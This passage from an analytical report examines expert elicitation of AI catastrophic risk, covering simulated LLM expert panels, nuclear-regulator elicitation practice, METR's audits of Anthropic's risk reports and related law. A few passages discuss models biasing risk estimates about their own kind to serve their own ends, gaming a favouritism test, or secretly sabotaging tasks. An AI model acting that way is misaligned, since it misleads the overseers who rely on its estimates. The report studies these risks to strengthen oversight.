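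They also measured how much the personas matter. In the first round, answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, and answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Replacing the five security specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the pooled answers to the Cybench questions by only two or three points. A panel of five personas on one model is therefore much closer to one expert than to five, and the same objection applies to Barrett and colleagues' 50 copies.

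Mixing different models helps more. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three and had them discuss a question in short messages until they agreed. The questions included the number of discs in a jar, whether a conference had accepted a paper, whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task, and who would win matches at the 2026 football World Cup. In all four areas, the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than an average of the models' separate answers.

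Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues repeated the first two tests with groups of copies of one model, and discussion did not improve their answers. SaferAI similarly found that a second round with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not worth running. Copies of one model have the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes, so discussion gives them little new information. In the jar test, a mixed group that discussed the question did better than one whose members only saw each other's numbers, which suggests that a mediator should pass on reasons as well as averages.

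Models from three different companies are not three independent experts, because they were trained on much of the same text. Jackson and colleagues rank comparisons between models as a primary research need and comparisons between prompts as a secondary one. That is the right order, given how little the personas changed the results.

### Are the tests necessary conditions?

Scalable Delphi accepts that nobody can check an estimate of an unobserved risk, but argues that any reliable estimator must meet two conditions. It must be accurate and well calibrated on similar quantities that can be checked, and its estimates must change when the evidence does. The paper's panels mostly met these conditions, and it treats their agreement with human experts as further support.

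One objection is that the panel can predict a hidden benchmark score by interpolation. It can place GPT-4o between a stronger and a weaker model because it is given both their scores. There are no equivalent figures for the number of ransomware gangs in a slightly safer world and a slightly more dangerous one, so the panel has to estimate that number by inferring the behaviour of criminals from a test score.

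The designers' own results support this objection. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 did almost equally well at predicting scores, with Brier scores of 0.146 each on Cybench and 0.128 and 0.127 on CyberGym. But their estimates of the number of gangs differed by a factor of 6.5. At least one estimate must be badly wrong, and the models' Brier scores are too close to show which.

The first condition is also probably not strictly necessary. Someone who negotiates with ransomware gangs for a living might judge their numbers very well without knowing how a given model scored on BountyBench.

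The test of whether a panel responds to evidence has a similar weakness, because a panel can pass it by overreacting. In a study of rising sea levels, the designers gave GPT-5.1 new measurements showing that the ice sheets had stayed within about half a millimetre of their earlier trend since 2018. Its median estimates fell by 11% to 28%, including a drop from 1,178 to 941 millimetres for 2300 under strong warming. The designers do not claim that a change this large was justified.

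Agreement with human experts is useful only if the humans are right. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecaster overestimated the success of novices using language models in Active Site's laboratory trial by about fivefold. A simulated panel that matched the forecasters perfectly would have made the same mistake.

The tests are still worth running, since a panel that can't predict a benchmark score from nearby ones shouldn't be used to estimate anything harder. Simulated experts also don't get tired, so an analyst could ask them hundreds of seed questions, while a human might be willing to answer only twenty. The results would be more informative about risk if the questions concerned it more directly, for example by asking for the outcome of an uplift trial or the total of reported ransoms in a year after the model's training data ended.

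### A model that judges its own kind

Jackson and colleagues object that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is in question, a problem they call epistemic circularity, which better accuracy tests might not remove. They also warn that as models become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their estimates may become more biased, or may even serve the models' own ends.

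Even without any bad intent, if a model doesn't recognise some route to harm, a copy of it on the expert panel won't recognise it either, and the safety case will leave that route out with apparent expert support. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score helped to define the "AI of late 2025", and copies of the same model then estimated how much damage criminals could do with an AI of that ability.

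Their estimates of total risk were far below the human panel's. This gap is weak evidence of bias, even though a biased judge would be expected to produce it. The ransom question may account for part of the gap, and Claude Opus 4.1, from the same developer, gave by far the highest estimates of attacks.

In Barrett and colleagues' results, the only defeater the panel rated unlikely was also the only one about models deceiving their developers. Barrett and colleagues did not ask any human experts, who might well have given a low figure too. A single answer from a small model proves nothing, but a safety case about scheming would depend heavily on answers to this kind of question.

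An analyst could test for favouritism by describing the same system to the panel twice, once as a product of the panel's own developer and once as a rival's. A consistent difference between the estimates would suggest favouritism. The test would miss a bias in favour of AI systems in general, and a model that identified the purpose of the test could adjust its estimates to pass.

Because human experts are scarce, Jackson and colleagues don't want to rule out simulated ones. They recommend hybrid panels in which people oversee the models' estimates, partly because officials may distrust a language model's number even where models forecast as well as people. Barrett and colleagues also favour mixed panels, and suggest showing the human members the models' predictions and reasons. The human experts should record their own estimates first to avoid anchoring on those predictions.

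## Auditing elicited judgements

An analyst who doubts a simulated panel's figure can run the panel again for a few dollars and read every intermediate answer. Nobody can rerun a human panel, because its members have since talked to one another and seen the result, so an outsider checking its figure depends on the organisers' record.

A perfect record of an elicitation can show whether suitable people answered the question that matters and whether the published figure follows from their answers, but it can't establish that an estimate such as a 20% chance of an unprecedented attack is correct.

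| What the organisers should record | What an outsider can then check |
|---|---|
| How they found the experts, who declined, and what they paid | Whether the panel leans towards one view |
| Each expert's employer, shareholdings and funding | Who gains from a high or a low answer |
| The exact question and all the briefing material | Whether the experts estimated the quantity the safety case needs |
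| Each expert's first and final estimates, with ranges | How far discussion moved people, and whether the average hides two clusters |
| Each expert's reasons | Whether several experts relied on the same report |
| Any exclusions, with the answers and the grounds | Whether the result changes if the excluded answers go back in |
| The pooling rule and the date the organisers fixed it | Whether they chose the rule after seeing the answers |
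| What evidence would change each estimate, and by how much | Whether the figure is out of date |

Organisers can easily forget the last item. If a member of the Cybench panel had written that they would double their estimate once a model completed a full simulated network attack, a reviewer in 2026 could have updated the figure without contacting anyone.

The Cybench workshop has one of the fullest records of the AI studies described so far, with first and final estimates and written reasons. But the record leaves out the answers of the two experts who misread the question, so nobody can recompute the result with those answers included.

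The 272-expert Delphi study explains how it recruited its panel and publishes pooled figures. The misuse safeguards sketch by Clymer and colleagues doesn't specify any record that its experts should leave. A thin record can hide a serious problem. If readers had seen only the pooled estimates, they would have mistaken the panels' different readings of the ransom question for ordinary disagreement.

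### What nuclear regulators learned

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began keeping such records after criticism of NUREG-1150, its 1980s study of the risk of severe accidents at five plants (Surry, Peach Bottom, Sequoyah, Grand Gulf and Zion). Experiments could not settle many of the inputs, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail, so the analysts asked experts. Reviewers of the 1987 draft criticised how the analysts had obtained and documented those opinions.

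The analysts ran the elicitation again for the final 1990 version. They recruited panels from national laboratories, universities and industry, trained them in stating probabilities, and left time between meetings for the experts to do their own calculations. Each expert then gave probability distributions in a private interview and explained the reasoning behind them. The analysts gave every expert equal weight, but they published the individual judgements in supporting volumes, so readers can apply different weights.

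Earthquake specialists had a different problem. In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the power industry's research institute each used experts to estimate seismic hazard at plants in the central and eastern United States. Their average estimates for the same sites differed widely, partly because a single expert's model of ground motion had a strong pull on Livermore's averages. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) looked into the disagreement and concluded that much of it came from how the two projects had handled their experts. In 1997 it published a procedure with four levels of effort:

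1. A small team reads the literature and judges the range of defensible views.
2. The team also contacts specialists who hold competing views.
3. The team brings those specialists together in workshops, where they challenge one another, and then makes its judgement.
4. Several evaluators each produce a full assessment, and a facilitator combines them.

The procedure separates roles that AI panels usually combine. A proponent argues for a particular model, a resource expert supplies data, and an evaluator weighs all the models, including any the evaluator favours. Evaluators try to represent the range of views that informed specialists would hold, rather than their own opinions.

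Studies at the two higher levels also have participatory peer review. Reviewers attend the workshops and object in writing while the team can still make changes, and the team must reply. A reviewer who sees only the finished report may discover after the experts have finished that the question was ambiguous, as Murray and colleagues did.

Under the Commission's 1996 guidance for its nuclear waste programme, experts should be willing to be publicly identified with their judgements and to declare potential conflicts of interest for the record. A Delphi study can combine this openness with anonymity if experts use code names during the rounds and the organisers publish their real names afterwards. In 2016, two of the Commission's staff, Jing Xing and Stephanie Morrow, collected practical lessons from the agency's past elicitations in a white paper.

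A full SSHAC study can take years. That is acceptable for assessing seismic hazard, but an AI developer may release several models in that time.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Developers' statements about risk are also expert judgements, although few developers present them that way. The fullest public record of outsiders checking these statements comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models and has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

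Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR was pleased with the process but warned that its own practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey in which employees judged what the model could do. METR (2026) thought the survey gave little information about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

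One answer can matter in a small survey. If all 15 respondents are recorded as saying no, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar staff who would say yes is 18%. If one of them actually left the question blank and would have said yes, the bound is 28%.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported that conclusion, as did the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. An auditor can therefore agree with a judgement but reject the evidence offered for it, and a developer that reported only the agreement would mislead its readers.

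A later survey of Anthropic staff raised the problem of wording. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic what question its staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. It also asked for the company's institutional view, and the views of key individuals such as Jared Kaplan, on a precisely defined quantity. Answers from named people to a defined question would be much closer to expert elicitation than a staff poll is.

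By October 2026, employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put their speed-up from the best internal model at about twelvefold on average. Someone who took this for the acceleration of Anthropic's AI progress would be far off, since METR put that at about twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to reconcile the two figures:

1. Progress depends on better algorithms and on more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate.
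2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up needed today is higher still, perhaps tenfold.

The result is close to the staff's twelvefold figure. But Cotra says that a figure substantially above or below ten is plausible, so the match only weakly supports the poll. The calculation is more useful as a warning about the poll question, because the answers to "how much faster are you?" and "how much faster is the company's AI improving?" can differ by a factor of six.

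### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A twofold acceleration matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capability improvements at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, partly because models had saturated its best tests.

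In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

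In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Both versions of Anthropic's sentence are compatible with, say, a 40% chance that the factor was above two, but only the private one conveyed something like that. Publishing a probability would have given public readers the same information at little commercial cost, since the number 40% wouldn't teach a rival how to train a model. Developers often have good reason to withhold evidence, but that reason rarely applies to the probability they based on it.

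### An assessment with most of its evidence missing

METR's own figure was based on much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

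Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Anthropic's composite benchmark index gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and Bot Mutiny reports that including other developers' models gave 1.4.

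The benchmark data alone therefore leave much unresolved, and METR's judgement also rested on other evidence. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

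METR handled redaction about as well as an outsider could. It had negotiated the right to disclose when Anthropic redacted something, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they can't tell whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion, particularly as METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

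Before the assessment, the public had to trust Anthropic's judgement of its own pace. With the table of redactions, it now has to trust METR's judgement of material that only METR and Anthropic have seen. This is an improvement, because METR takes no payment from Anthropic and has no product to release. But outsiders can't dispute METR's reasoning line by line, as they can with the experts' reasoning in NUREG-1150.

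Redactions have mattered less elsewhere. When METR reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" that, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Commenting on that evaluation for METR, Sato listed the redactions, which included details of the checklist, and said none had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, contains a similar statement.

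A developer's right to veto a review is a bigger problem than its right to redact one, because the published reviews may be a favourable selection and readers cannot count the rest. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion. They expected later engagements to have different terms.

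External reviewers, like developers, tend to describe risk in words rather than numbers. METR's verdicts on catastrophic risk are "low" and "very low", which readers can interpret as differently as Kent's colleagues interpreted "serious possibility". The clearest single percentage in the November work, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, is AI's share of the acceleration, not a probability of harm. Righetti's reviewers did give their own numbers for expected deaths, but they were checking an independent researcher's model, not a developer's.

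### A threshold met by expectation

At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. METR published on 5 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that on 10 November it told investors it had met the threshold. Anthropic based the later claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

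Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She had already concluded from the public version that Anthropic was past the threshold.

Different baselines complicate this reading. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If that earlier rate was, say, 20% above METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 times would be only about 1.6 times by the policy's measure. People who accept all the same measurements could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had observed a doubling, because they use different baselines.

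Letting expectations trigger a threshold makes sense because observations arrive late. The August report described the situation on 15 July, and a change in trend takes several models to confirm. A company that waited for proof of a doubling could be well past it by then.

But an expectation is an elicited judgement, and little about this one is on record. Anthropic's sentence doesn't specify who held the expectation, how probable the doubling had to be, which future models it concerned or when it was expected. An auditor with full access to the data could check a claim about what Anthropic had observed, but checking an expectation would require the estimates and reasons of the people who made the determination, ideally written down before METR's report appeared. It would also help to know what would prove them wrong, such as the index growing at less than twice the old rate over the next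 two generations of models.

### What the law requires

All these reviews took place because Anthropic agreed to them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on choosing external reviewers and on their access, but it is the company's own document. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

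The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories of its safety chapter commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk, either as a probability distribution or as a qualitative score such as "moderate". They must also forecast when their models will reach higher tiers of risk, and justify the forecast with its assumptions and uncertainties. They may draw on surveys and on forecasts combined across companies, so the Code already allows expert elicitation.

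Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers who search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The evaluators test the model but don't have to redo the developer's risk estimate. Signatories send the full report to the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary or nothing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk and how they use third parties. For each new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators or to state a probability. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and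 were reasonable in the circumstances. It would be hard to prove that a risk rating of "low" was false, but somewhat easier to prove that a company published 1% when its own experts had privately agreed on 10%.

Under SB 53, a developer may remove trade secrets from a published document, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the original for five years, which preserves a record for a later audit even if nobody outside the company can read it at the time.

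### Experts with a stake in the answer

A developer's employees usually own shares in it, and their estimates can delay a product they have spent a year building. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks has come from the AI companies. Anthropic's August wording was firmer in public than in private, in the direction that kept it below a threshold. The wording is one sentence in a long report and may have been an honest attempt at brevity.

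A developer's interests can favour either a high or a low estimate. Rapid progress may worry regulators but attract investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it announced that it had met the threshold. An auditor therefore can't correct for a developer's stake by adding a fixed margin to every estimate.

The argument for using insiders anyway is that outsiders have been worse informed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent outside researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and its assessment put the speedup at twofold only after the team had seen the internal data. Six weeks before that assessment, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already reported a speedup of 1.5 times or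 more.

Even with access to the data, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, according to Brinsa. They knew facts that outsiders didn't, but this gave them no special skill at turning those facts into a probability. Neither group's calibration on this question is known.

The seismic procedure gives a developer's staff and people without a stake separate roles, which is better than choosing between the two groups. The staff can serve as proponents and resource experts, who supply the data and argue for their reading of it, while the people without a stake act as evaluators and state the probabilities. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to this arrangement but lacked a second set of reviewers who could see the same material and challenge METR's reading before publication. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can examine a reactor company's proprietary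 data without releasing them, and an AI regulator with similar powers could do the same with the evidence METR had to leave out.

Evaluators have interests as well. METR accepts no payment, but it needs free tokens and continued access from the companies it assesses, and a company that dislikes one review can decline the next. A legal right of access would remove that pressure. Delaying the release of redacted material, instead of withholding it permanently, would partly remove it too. Details of how Anthropic trained its models in 2026 will be worth much less to a rival in 2029, so a developer could promise in advance to release such details after three years, along with the estimates its experts made at the time.
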